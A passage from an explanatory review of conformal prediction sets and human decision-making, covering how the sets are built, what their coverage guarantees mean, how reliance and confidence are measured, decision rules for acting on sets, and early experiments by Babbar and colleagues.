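# How people use machine prediction sets, and whether their stated confidence tracks their measured performance

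## What prediction sets are, and how reliance and confidence are measured

A prediction set is a short list of possible answers that a machine-learning model gives for one case, instead of a single answer. It usually comes with a stated coverage, which is the rate at which such lists contain the true answer, for example nine times in ten. The standard way to reach a chosen coverage is conformal prediction, a family of methods that works with almost any existing model. Vladimir Vovk and his co-workers developed these methods from the late 1990s onward.

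Since 2022, several research groups have shown people prediction sets and asked them to use the sets to make decisions. They record which answers people choose, how long they take and how often they are right. Many also ask people how confident they were, how useful they found the set and how much they trusted the model. These ratings are much easier to collect than checked answers, so it matters whether they rise and fall with performance.

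An image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into a fixed list of labels, normally returns only the most likely label. For a photograph of a fox squirrel half hidden behind a branch, that might be "marmot", which is wrong and gives the viewer no hint of what else the animal could be. A prediction set for the same photograph might contain both "marmot" and "fox squirrel". The set is less definite, but it includes the right answer and narrows perhaps a thousand labels down to two. Larger sets also go with greater uncertainty in the model, so the set for a clear photograph of the same animal might contain only "fox squirrel".

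The appeal of prediction sets is clearest in medicine. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where the most likely diagnosis is a stomach ache, but the doctor most needs to know whether stomach cancer is still possible, which a single best guess would not show.

Experiments compare prediction sets with simpler displays. A top-1 display shows only the model's most likely label, and a top-k display shows the k most likely, with k the same for easy and hard cases. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) showed participants a photograph with, depending on their group, the top label and its probability, the top ten labels and their probabilities, or a prediction set sorted by the model's confidence. In *Conformal Prediction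 Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) did not reveal how the model ranked the labels in the set. Neither study's prediction sets included a probability for each label, and people had to use their own strategy to choose one answer.

### How split conformal prediction builds a set

The most widely used version of the method is split conformal prediction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) presents it as a short procedure that does not change the trained model. The model only needs to give a probability for each possible label. These probabilities need not be accurate, and in neural networks they are often too high.

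1. Set aside n cases with known answers that the model did not see in training. This is the calibration set.
2. Give each of these cases a score: 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true label. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
3. Choose a tolerable error rate α, such as 0.1 for 90% coverage. Take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/n quantile of the scores as the threshold, where the brackets mean "round up". In practice this means sorting the scores and counting up to number ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ from the bottom.
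4. For a new case, compute 1 minus the model's probability for every possible label, and keep each label whose score is at or below the threshold.

As an invented example, suppose there are nine held-out photographs and α is 0.2, for a target of 80%. Suppose also that the model gave their true labels probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. The scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. Since (9+1) × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.70, so a prediction set includes every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.30.

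For the photograph of the half-hidden squirrel, the model gives marmot 0.42, fox squirrel 0.33 and beaver 0.12, and spreads the rest over other animals. Marmot scores 0.58 and fox squirrel 0.67, so both are in the set. Beaver scores 0.88 and is excluded. For the clear photograph, the model gives fox squirrel 0.96. No other label can reach the 0.30 needed for inclusion, so the set has one member.

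A third photograph might be so blurred that no label reaches 0.30, which leaves the set empty. This is a weakness of this simplest score. Angelopoulos and Bates note that it produces the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard groups of cases too seldom and easy ones more often than necessary. Other scores cover hard and easy groups more evenly, and the calibration step is the same for any score.

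Most of the experiments with people use Regularized Adaptive Prediction Sets (RAPS), a method designed by Angelopoulos and colleagues. RAPS ranks the labels from most to least probable and scores each one by the running total of probability, plus a penalty for every place beyond a chosen rank. The penalty keeps out the many improbable labels, whose order is mostly noise. With one classifier at 90% coverage, RAPS sets held 2 labels on average, compared with 19 for the same method without the penalty.

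### Why the guarantee holds only on average

A new set built this way contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α and, if no scores are tied, at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1). With nine held-out cases and α at 0.2, the probability is between 80% and 90%. With a thousand cases and α at 0.1, it is between 90% and 90.1%.

The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the held-out cases and the new case were equally likely to come in any order. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain why this is enough in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. If the nine old photographs and the new one are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from first to tenth. It is at or below the eighth smallest old score exactly when it is among the lowest eight of all ten scores, which has a probability of eight in ten.

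This argument holds for a model of any quality, but a worse model produces less useful sets. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme case of scores that are random noise, where each set would be a random selection of labels just large enough to contain the correct one at the required rate. High coverage is therefore not evidence that a set will help anyone, since a list of every possible label has perfect coverage.

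The promised rate is also an average over cases, so it can hide failures in particular groups. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B, and a method whose sets always contain the truth for group A and never for group B. Coverage is still 90%, as promised. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that no method can guarantee the rate exactly for each individual case without assumptions about how the data arise. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) explains that when the features of a case vary continuously, a method that met this stricter standard for every possible distribution would have to return trivial sets. Designers can guarantee coverage for groups they name in advance, but this takes more data.

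The coverage guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, because each set is a random draw and another draw would have produced a different threshold. For α = 0.1 and a thousand calibration cases, Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that actual coverage will typically lie between 88% and 92%. With nine cases, as in the squirrel example, their formula gives a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points around the 80% target.

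People easily mistake an average over many cases for a probability about the set in front of them. Hullman and colleagues find applied papers that describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty, and they compare the error with the common misreading of a 95% confidence interval as a statement about that one interval. The same error can appear in an experiment's own instructions. In one task, Cresswell and colleagues asked participants to name the emotion in a Reddit comment. Under one comment, the screen read "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by admiration, approval and optimism. The 92% is an average over all the comments. The rate for sets of three labels could be higher or lower, and Cresswell and colleagues warn that the guarantee may not extend to subgroups such as the cases with large sets. A participant who took the screen literally would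 have held a belief about each set that the method does not support.

Exchangeability can also fail outright. Zhang and colleagues sized their sets on clean photographs, then showed participants many photographs with heavy blur, snow or frost added. Researchers call such cases out-of-distribution because they are unlike those used to train the model and size its sets. The sets may still contain the true label most of the time, but no theorem guarantees how often.

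### What participants do

Accuracy is the share of cases in which a participant's final answer matches the recorded right answer. Cresswell and colleagues compute it for each participant, so one person's fraction correct over 50 or 100 trials is a single observation. Nearly every experiment reports accuracy, but Hullman and colleagues criticize it as a measure of good decisions for two reasons. First, a sound judgment can be scored as an error. A doctor may rightly judge from a photograph that melanoma is the most likely diagnosis, but the patient turns out to have psoriasis. Second, accuracy counts all mistakes equally, although a missed melanoma does far more harm than an unnecessary test. Both criticisms have force for medical images, but not much when participants label photographs of household objects and earn the same bonus for each correct label.

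The adoption rate is the share of decisions in which a person picks an answer from the set. Comparing it with coverage, the share of sets that contain the correct answer, gives a rough check on whether people rely on the sets too much. If coverage is 90% and a person's adoption rate is 98%, then in at least 8% of cases that person has picked from a set that lacks the correct answer. Equal rates are only weak evidence of appropriate reliance, because a person with a 90% adoption rate could be picking from every set that lacks the correct answer and rejecting some that contain it. Adoption also doesn't show that the set influenced the person, who might have given the same answer without it.

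Response time is the time between the case appearing and the participant entering an answer. It is easy to record but hard to interpret, because a slow answer may come from careful thought about the alternatives or just from reading a long list. Paid online participants also have a reason to hurry.

Over-reliance means following the model's output when it is wrong. For a prediction set, the natural equivalent is choosing an answer from a set that lacks the true one. But a participant can also choose a wrong answer from a set that contains the true one, which is impossible with a single recommendation. A participant who picked "admiration" for the Reddit comment would have made this mistake. Such errors raise the adoption rate and lower accuracy, but they do not count as over-reliance.

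Researchers do not agree on how to measure over-reliance, even with single recommendations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of people who made decisions with AI advice. The studies were selected from 729 search results because they used behavioural measures of appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Thirteen of the 22 report over-reliance. The review's main text uses that term for any acceptance of wrong advice, but the formula in its appendix counts only the correct first answers that participants changed to incorrect ones because of the advice. The formula divides that count by the number of cases in which the first answer and the advice differed.

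The choice of formula can change the result substantially. Suppose a participant answers twenty questions, first alone and then with advice, and the advice is wrong on ten of them. On four of those ten, the participant had already made the same mistake and keeps the answer. On the other six, the participant's first answer was right, but the participant switches to the wrong advice on three. The participant has therefore accepted wrong advice on seven of the ten questions, which is 70% over-reliance. The appendix formula divides switches from right to wrong by all disagreements between the first answer and the advice, so it also includes questions on which the advice was right. If the participant's first answer was wrong on four of those, there were ten disagreements in all, and three ended in a switch from right to wrong, which gives 30%.

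The two figures reflect different definitions of reliance. Raees and Papangelis assign ten of the 22 studies to a "traditional" view, which defines reliance only by whether the advice and the final answer were correct. Another ten follow the "appropriateness" view, which Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. It excludes cases in which the person and the model agreed from the start, because agreement cannot show whether the advice influenced the person. Relative AI reliance is how often people who began with a wrong answer and got right advice switched to the advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people who began with a right answer and got wrong advice kept their answer. The participant with the twenty questions did so three times out of six, so their relative self-reliance is 50%. The remaining two studies take a "dominance" view, which classifies outcomes by whether the technology's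 influence was beneficial or harmful.

The same behavior can have conflicting labels under different definitions of reliance. Someone who starts with a wrong answer, gets correct advice and ends with the right answer shows "appropriate reliance" under the traditional view, "correct AI reliance" under the appropriateness view and "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view. A reader who compares over-reliance figures across papers has to check each paper's definition.

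Measures that depend on a change of mind also require participants to give an answer before they see the prediction set. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review collected this first answer. The other two, by Zhang and colleagues and Cresswell and colleagues, showed participants the case and the prediction set together. Experiments of that design can measure influence only by comparing groups, one of which works unaided. This comparison can show that prediction sets changed the average answer, but not which of a participant's answers they changed.

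### What participants report

Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, collected the three self-reports that matter most here, each on a scale from 1 to 10. For every image, participants rated their confidence in their own answer and the usefulness of the model's prediction. At the end of the survey, after 18 images, they rated their overall trust in the model.

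Stated confidence is a person's rating of how likely their own answer is to be right. Rated usefulness is their rating of how much the model's output helped, which Babbar and colleagues call "reported utility". A trust rating concerns the model as a whole. These three ratings need not rise or fall together. For example, a person may be confident in an answer because it was obvious, but find the prediction set unnecessary and have no opinion of the model.

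If a participant rates confidence on each of 18 images, an analyst can check whether the higher ratings go with correct answers. The same participant gives only one trust rating, which the analyst can compare only with an average or with other people's trust ratings. Unless participants already know the right answer, their usefulness ratings record how helpful the list seemed, and a plausible list that omits the right answer may seem very helpful.

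Self-reports are common even in research that puts behaviour first. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 added a subjective measure. Eight asked about confidence and four about usefulness. To measure trust, five used a standard questionnaire on trust in automation and four used a simple rating of perceived trust. Zhang and colleagues instead asked people how many dollars they would pay to have the same display again, so one can compare their answers with the money the display earned them.

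### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

Research on automation distinguishes trust from reliance, largely because of a 2004 paper by John Lee and Katrina See. *In AI We Trust?* (2019) reports that Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the view that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Other researchers had defined it as an intention or a behaviour. In Lee and See's account, reliance is what the person then does, such as entering the answer the model suggested.

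*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on explainable AI, argues that questionnaires suit attitudes such as trust, that records of action suit behaviours such as reliance, and that neither method works well for the other purpose. Seeing someone accept a suggestion does not show that they trusted it, since they may have been short of time or had no idea of the answer. Raees and Papangelis note that a high trust rating may mean only that the model kept agreeing with what the person already believed.

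People's ratings of an assistant can differ widely from how much they rely on it. Participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) rated one assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 and still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. But attitudes are one cause of behaviour, so ratings probably carry some information about reliance, though how much has to be measured.

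Raees and Papangelis conclude that subjective measures capture how people perceive an AI system and do not validate their reliance on it. That is a sound warning about what the measures mean, but the review does not measure how well trust predicts reliance, because it sorts and counts constructs without pooling their data. Its evidence is also narrow because 20 of the 22 studies recruited novices, mostly paid online workers, and most tasks had one fixed right answer.

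### Calibration and discrimination

Stated confidence has an advantage over a trust rating, which is that every answer is either right or wrong, so there is something definite to hold it against. The comparison involves two separate properties. Confidence is calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies, so that a person is right on 80% of the answers they give at 80%. It discriminates when it is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. (The word "calibration" also names the step that sizes conformal sets. That step concerns the model's lists and has no bearing on how well a person judges their own answers.)

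Suppose two people each answer ten questions, and both average 80% confidence and get eight right. The first says 80% every time. The second says 100% on five answers, all of which are right, and 60% on the other five, of which three are right. Both people are calibrated, meaning that at each confidence level they used, the share of right answers matches their stated confidence. But only the second person's confidence discriminates between right and wrong answers. It averages 85% on right answers and 60% on wrong ones, a gap of 25 points, while the first person's gap is zero. A supervisor deciding which answers to double-check could use the second person's confidence to narrow the search to five answers that include both mistakes, but the first person's confidence would not help.

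A third person shows why averages are not enough. This one says 100% on five answers and gets three of them right, then says 60% on five and gets all of them right. Average confidence is again 80%, and again eight answers are right. Yet this person is not calibrated, and discriminates in the wrong direction, with an average of 75% on right answers and 100% on wrong ones. An experiment that reports only a group's mean confidence and mean accuracy cannot tell these three people apart. (Ten answers would of course be far too few to establish any of this about a real person.)

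Raees and Papangelis and the studies they review use "discriminate" to mean telling correct advice from incorrect advice. A person could do this well and still report the same confidence on every answer.

Coverage is how often the prediction sets contain the true answer. Someone who always chooses from the sets can be right at most that often, and will usually be right less often because they can pick a wrong answer from a set that contains the true one. A participant who is told that coverage is 90% may nonetheless assume that the answer they pick is also 90% likely to be right.

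A confidence rating from 1 to 10 is not a probability. One participant may use 7 for "fairly sure" and another may use it for a guess, and neither has said that the answer has a 70% chance of being right. An average rating of 8 alongside an accuracy of 80% is therefore no evidence of calibration. Ratings can still show whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, or whether a display that raises confidence also raises accuracy. To test calibration, an experimenter has to ask participants how likely it is, from 0% to 100%, that the answer they just gave is correct.

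## How a prediction set can be turned into a decision

A prediction set narrows down the possible answers without showing which of the remaining ones is most likely. A doctor who sees "pneumonia, COVID-19" still has to choose a treatment, and knowing that such lists contain the correct diagnosis 95% of the time is not enough to determine which one. Hullman and colleagues describe several strategies that a person could follow, and the same set can lead to different beliefs and actions depending on the strategy. Zhang and colleagues found that image labellers did vary in how they used prediction sets. Before calling a participant's choice a mistake, a researcher therefore has to work out what the participant should have done with the set.

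### From a set to a belief

Hullman and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, A, B and C. Before seeing any prediction, a person gives A a probability of 1/2, B 1/3 and C 1/6. The model's sets contain the true answer 95% of the time (α = 0.05), and it returns the set {B, C}, which excludes the person's first choice.

One strategy is to use the set to check that first answer. If A had been in the set, the person would have kept it. Since A is missing, the person gives the set's members a total probability of 0.95 and divides this in proportion to their earlier probabilities. The person had considered B twice as likely as C, so B gets about 0.63 and C about 0.32, which leaves 0.05 for A. The person therefore switches to B.

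Someone who treats the set as the only options rules out A and gives B a probability of 2/3 and C 1/3. The choice is again B, but this person has no reason to take precautions against A, which could matter if A were a dangerous disease.

Another person might spread belief evenly over the set, with 0.5 for B and 0.5 for C. This person ignores the earlier knowledge that B is twice as common and so chooses between them at random. The strategy is a fair description of someone who knows nothing about the subject, such as a beginner who sees a list of unfamiliar plant names.

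How well this strategy works depends on the length of the list. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) simulated two users of a plant identification system. An expert picks the right species whenever it is in the set, so the expert's accuracy equals coverage. A guesser picks a member at random, so with a set of ten that contains the right species, the guesser has one chance in ten. The standard conformal method at 90% coverage gave sets of only 1.57 species on average, but for 421 of the 1,081 species the sets contained the right name less than half the time. With a stricter method, the sets contained the right name more than half the time for every species, but they averaged 780 species. Such long lists help the simulated expert but are useless to the guesser. A real expert would also struggle with the effort of reading 780 names, which the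 simulation ignores.

The ideal user in the framework of Hullman and colleagues is a Bayesian who knows how often each set appears when the true answer is A, when it is B and when it is C. The table below gives invented numbers for 600 cases that fit the example. The answers occur at the expected rates of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the sets leave out the true answer in 30 cases, which gives 95% coverage.

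| Set shown | Cases | Truth is A | Truth is B | Truth is C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 200 | 190 | 10 | 0 |
| {A, B} | 200 | 90 | 110 | 0 |
| {B, C} | 200 | 20 | 80 | 100 |

When this Bayesian sees {B, C}, the probabilities are 0.5 for C, 0.4 for B and 0.1 for A, and the best choice is C. The person who used the set as a check chose B. C is the rarest answer overall, but this model returns {B, C} for every C and for fewer than half of the Bs. The true answer is missing from {B, C} 10% of the time, compared with 5% on average over all sets. Nobody could work out either fact from the set and its stated coverage.

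### The rational benchmark

The rational benchmark is the average performance an ideal Bayesian would achieve with the available information. Researchers can use it to estimate how much a display could have helped, separately from how much it did help. The value of information is the expected loss without the signal minus the expected loss with it, assuming the person makes the best use of what they know in both cases.

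Suppose each wrong answer in the table loses one point and a right answer loses nothing. Without the sets, the best policy is to answer A every time, which is wrong in half the cases, so the expected loss is 1/2. With the sets, the best policy is to answer A for {A}, B for {A, B} and C for {B, C}. This gives 190 + 110 + 100 = 400 right answers out of 600, so the expected loss is 1/3. The value of information is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 of a point per case, or 100 extra right answers over the 600 cases.

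The person who checks their first answer would say A, A and B for the three sets and be right 360 times, gaining 60 of the 100 extra right answers available. Someone who splits belief evenly would do better, with about 380 right answers, because in this table the earlier beliefs favor the wrong member of both two-member sets. If the answers inside each set had occurred in proportion to the overall rates, the checker would have matched the Bayesian and the even-splitter would have done worse. A person who knows only the coverage cannot tell which of these situations they are in.

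Some evidence shows how far people fall short of the benchmark, though it comes from ordinary AI predictions rather than prediction sets. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports a task in which the AI's predictions carried about 65% of the total possible information value, while people's unaided decisions carried about 15%. When people saw the predictions, their decisions reached only about 30%, so they left much of the predictions' value unused.

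The benchmark is an upper limit that participants cannot fairly be expected to reach, because the Bayesian knows the whole table. A participant who labels 50 or 100 photographs, with perhaps a thousand possible labels, sees too few to learn such a table.

The example also illustrates both criticisms that Hullman and colleagues make of accuracy as a measure of good decisions. Even the ideal Bayesian is wrong in a third of all cases, and in half of the cases where the set is {B, C}. A person who always answers A to that set is right one time in ten, but over a handful of trials could easily get more answers right than the Bayesian.

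Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. Suppose the penalty for missing an A is ten points, perhaps because A is a heart attack, while the penalty for missing a B or a C is still one. For the 200 cases with the set {B, C}, answering C would add 200 penalty points for the 20 missed As and 80 for the missed Bs, a total of 280. Answering A would add only 180. The best response to {B, C} is now A, which is outside the set and wrong in 90% of these cases. People who gave that response would score very poorly in an experiment that measured only accuracy.

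### When a person is right to leave the set

People often know things that the model does not. A doctor may have a blood test result, for example, while the model has only an image. Suppose the blood test points to diagnosis A in 1,000 cases, and A is correct in 980 of them. If the model's sets omit a true A 5% of the time, regardless of the blood test result, they will leave out A in 49 of those 980 cases. Even if they also leave out A in all 20 cases where it is wrong, A is correct in 49 of the 69 cases where the set omits it, or 71%, so the doctor should stay with A.

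Some researchers count "wrong" departures, meaning cases where a person rejected a set that contained the truth. This count cannot show by itself that people trusted the sets too little, because even a sensible policy is bound to produce some of these errors. There could be up to 20 of them here, but a doctor who had switched every time would have corrected at most those 20 answers and made 49 correct answers wrong.

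*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar objection to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is to follow the AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Nobody can do that without already knowing the answer. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 questions, the AI is right on 70 and the person on 30, and the person has no way to tell which questions are which. The best policy is to follow the AI every time, even though this means accepting 30 wrong recommendations, which the usual definition would count as over-reliance.

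Guo and colleagues instead define the level of reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI, and compare it with the level that a rational person with the same information would choose. They then divide the loss in payoff into the part that comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall and the part that comes from following it in the wrong cases. The two parts may need different remedies, since telling people how accurate the AI is might correct the overall level but would not help them pick out the cases where it fails.

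Private information also makes the rational benchmark uncertain. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) points out that a benchmark based on the model's information is too low if people have further relevant information, and that researchers may not know whether they do. One partial remedy is to give people's decisions to the imaginary rational agent as an extra signal. If the benchmark rises, their decisions contained relevant information that the model lacked. This requires a record of what people would have answered without the set.

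### Choosing the act with the best worst case

The strategies so far turn a set into probabilities, or something close to them. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, study a rule that needs no probabilities. For each available action, the person finds the worst result that could follow if the truth is in the set, then chooses the action whose worst result is best.

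Kiyani and colleagues give a medical example in which a model classifies chest X-rays and a decision-maker chooses one of four actions. They used AI to help draw up the following scores, where higher is better.

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
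| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If the set is {pneumonia, COVID-19}, antibiotics and quarantine could each score as little as 3, and doing nothing would score 0. Additional testing scores at least 7 for either disease, so the rule selects it, even though it is not the ideal response to either one.

Whenever the true condition is in the set, the action the rule chooses scores at least its worst value over the set. The true condition is in the set at least 95% of the time, so the decision-maker gets at least that score at least 95% of the time. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for α below 0.5, no other rule based on the sets alone gives a better guarantee of this kind in the least favourable circumstances. Like coverage, the guarantee holds on average over patients.

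Economists have worked on the same idea. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes acting as if an estimated set were certain to be correct, and calls this an obvious but rarely applied step. *Certified Decisions* (2025) proves that for any decision with a guaranteed limit on its loss, there is some confidence set for which choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss does at least as well, but the result does not identify which set to use.

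The rule suits someone who wants to avoid bad results with high probability. It is less suitable for someone who wants the best average result, because it ignores losses that occur when the truth is outside the set. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (Wang and Dobriban, 2026) includes those losses. If L_in is an action's largest loss inside the set and L_out is its largest loss outside, the action's worst expected loss is L_in + α × (L_out − L_in). The second term applies only if L_out is larger than L_in.

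Wang and Dobriban's version of the X-ray task shows when the difference between the two rules matters. Suppose the set is {normal} and α is 0.1. In the original table, taking no action has a loss of 0 if the patient is healthy and up to 10 otherwise. Its worst expected loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1, well below the 6 for additional testing, so both rules recommend no action. Wang and Dobriban then multiply the losses for severe mistakes by ten. The worst expected loss of taking no action rises to 0.1 × 100 = 10, while testing stays at 6, so the corrected rule recommends testing but the original rule still recommends no action. Under the new table, losses from Kiyani and colleagues' method rose sharply as α grew, while those from the corrected method remained stable. Under the original table, the two rules gave nearly identical results on ordinary conformal sets.

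Both rules assume that the action does not alter the thing predicted. This holds for whether a patient had pneumonia, but not always for whether the patient recovers, which antibiotics may change. For such cases, *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) gives each action its own set of likely outcomes, then compares the actions by the worst outcome in each set.

The worst-case rule is of little help in the image-labelling experiments. When a prediction set contains two or more labels, any of them could be wrong. If all wrong labels are equally bad, every choice has the same worst case, and the participant needs another way to decide.

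### Sets compared with calibrated probabilities

Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, explains that the choice between showing calibrated probabilities and showing a set depends on the user's aim. A user who wants the best average result needs the probability of each possible answer. If the aim is instead a result that holds with high probability, the user can apply the worst-case rule to a well-chosen set and do just as well without seeing the probabilities.

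The X-ray table shows what the first kind of user would miss. Suppose the patient certainly has either pneumonia or COVID-19. Quarantine then has the best average score if the probability of pneumonia is below 1/3, antibiotics if it is above 5/8, and testing if it is in between. The set {pneumonia, COVID-19} is compatible with all three ranges. A commenter on a March 2024 blog post by Jessica Hullman complained more generally that a set doesn't indicate which members are more credible, and that this becomes serious when one particular decision is very important.

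Probabilities also adapt more easily to different users. Two doctors who disagree about how harmful a missed diagnosis is can each apply their own judgment of the harm to the same calibrated forecast. With a set, the designer has already chosen α for both doctors. Kiyani and colleagues' optimal sets also depend on the table of scores, and the researchers leave open whether one set could serve many cautious users with different priorities.

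The case for prediction sets starts with the fact that good probabilities are hard to get. Conformal coverage holds even when the model's probabilities are poor, as long as the new cases resemble the old ones. Even calibrated probabilities can be uninformative. Simeone points out that a forecast that gives every patient the overall rate of each condition is perfectly calibrated.

Even reasonably good probabilities can lead to decisions that many people would find unacceptable. In the X-ray experiment, Kiyani and colleagues compared their sets with a policy that treated the model's calibrated probabilities as correct and maximized the average score. That policy achieved the highest average score, but it chose no action for more than 60% of the patients with COVID-19. The set-based method at α = 0.02 did so for under 10%, and its average score was less than 5% lower. This is good evidence for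 sets if the main aim is to avoid such mistakes, but weaker evidence against probabilities, since a user who thought those mistakes so serious could have given them a worse score in the table.

Sets may also fit the way people already work. In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024), Hullman notes that they resemble doctors' lists of possible diagnoses and can help rule serious conditions in or out. She adds in her March post that a set with a faulty guarantee might still be useful if it prompts someone to think more broadly. That benefit would not depend on the calculations above, and only experiments with people can show whether it exists.

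## Ratings and accuracy in the first experiments with prediction sets

Babbar and colleagues ran two of the earliest experiments on whether prediction sets help people. In the first, participants labelled photographs using either the model's top label or a prediction set. In the second, one group saw ordinary prediction sets, while the other saw smaller sets and had to label some images without help. The researchers recorded accuracy and ratings of confidence, usefulness and trust in both experiments.

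The photographs came from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of very small colour pictures in 100 categories. The classifier correctly classified only about 65% of them, so its performance is now just of historical interest. People's reactions to its sets still matter, because better models also produce some sets that lack the right answer.

### A top label compared with a set

For the first experiment, Babbar and colleagues recruited 30 people on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and divided them into two groups of 15. Everyone labelled the same 18 images. One group saw the model's top label beside each image, and the other saw a RAPS prediction set built for 90% coverage. Before the main task, each person labelled three easy images, and the researchers excluded anyone who got one wrong.

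The researchers sorted the test images into three bands by the model's uncertainty and took six from each. In every band, they chose two images where the top label was wrong but the prediction set contained the right one. They note that this matches the model's accuracy of about 65%, which suggests that the top label was right on the other twelve images. If so, the conditions were very favourable to prediction sets, because the right label was in the set for every image, while a person who always copied the top label would have scored 67%.

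Accuracy was nevertheless 0.76 in both groups. Each cell below gives the figure for the top-label group first, then the figure for the set group. The row for the middle band is calculated from the other three rows, assuming that every image counts equally.

| Images | Accuracy | Rated usefulness (1–10) | Stated confidence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.76, 0.76 | 5.43, 6.94 | 7.21, 7.88 |
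| Easiest six | 0.90, 0.87 | 6.07, 6.35 | 7.88, 8.82 |
| Middle six (calculated) | 0.74, 0.75 | 4.92, 7.19 | 7.11, 7.86 |
| Hardest six | 0.64, 0.66 | 5.30, 7.28 | 6.64, 6.96 |

Average trust in the model was 5.87 in the top-label group and 8.00 in the set group, the largest difference in the experiment. Almost all of the rise in rated usefulness came from the middle and hardest images. Usefulness ratings for those images rose by about two points, but accuracy on them rose by only one or two percentage points, so someone who saw only the ratings would overestimate how much the sets helped.

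Gains and losses in accuracy may have cancelled out. A set can help someone avoid a wrong top label, but its extra labels can also lead someone away from a right one. Babbar and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for the images where the top label was wrong, so their results cannot confirm this. The sets may also have been useful in ways that accuracy does not capture, such as by saving effort, but they report no measure of time or effort.

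Fifteen people per group is also too few to rule out a worthwhile gain in accuracy. The paper's margins of error imply a 95% interval of about −7 to +7 percentage points for the difference in accuracy. If sets raised accuracy by five points, an experiment of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about three times in ten. The result is good evidence against a very large benefit, but a moderate benefit or harm remains possible. The overall rise in confidence is also uncertain (p = 0.08), with an interval from about −0.1 to 1.4 points on the ten-point scale.

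### Confidence on the easy images

On the six easiest images, confidence was almost one point higher in the set group (p = 0.013), while accuracy was three percentage points lower. The interval for the accuracy difference runs from a fall of about 11 points to a rise of about 5, so the result doesn't show that sets made people worse at easy images. The rise in confidence is one of ten comparisons in the paper, and a standard correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005. The differences in trust and overall usefulness meet that threshold, but the rise in confidence does not.

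Small prediction sets may explain the higher confidence on easy images. A single top label looks the same whether the model gives it a high or low probability, but a set with only one or two labels suggests that nearly all the others are unlikely. A person who was already fairly sure of the answer could take this as confirmation.

A third group of participants, which the published paper leaves out, complicates this explanation. Babbar's master's thesis, *Set Valued Predictions for Human-AI Teams* (2022), describes 15 people who labelled the same images with the help of the top label and three others chosen at random from the 100 categories. These lists were about as long as the conformal sets, which averaged 3.75 labels for this dataset. On the easy images, the group's average confidence was 8.74, nearly the same as the 8.82 for conformal sets, although its accuracy was only 0.81. The random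 labels contained no information about the model's uncertainty. They may have raised confidence just by making the top label look better in comparison.

Participants did rate the random lists lower than the conformal sets on the other measures. Over all 18 images, the random lists scored 5.01 for usefulness and 5.73 for trust, compared with 6.94 and 8.00 for the conformal sets. These comparisons are rough, because Babbar recruited the third group separately and some of the thesis's p-values for it do not match the effect sizes printed beside them.

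The published abstract overstates the first experiment by saying that conformal sets improve the performance of human-AI teams compared with the top label alone. The body of the paper reports no significant difference in accuracy. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) repeats the stronger claim, citing the paper as empirical evidence that advice in the form of sets can boost human accuracy. The second experiment did find an accuracy gain, but it compared two kinds of set with each other.

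### How the model leaves some cases to the person

The second experiment tested a remedy for sets that are too long to be useful. An older conformal method, which lacks the RAPS penalty on long sets, gave more than 20% of the CIFAR-100 images sets of over 15 labels. If the longest sets were simply withheld, people would have to label those images without help and might do no better than the model. The coverage guarantee would also fail, because the threshold would be calculated from all images but sets would be shown for only some of them.

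Babbar and colleagues instead combined conformal prediction with learning to defer, in which a model is trained to pass some cases to a person. They call the combination D-CP. It works as follows:

1. Collect an expert's answers to the training images, or simulate them. For CIFAR-100, Babbar and colleagues simulated an expert who was right 70% of the time.
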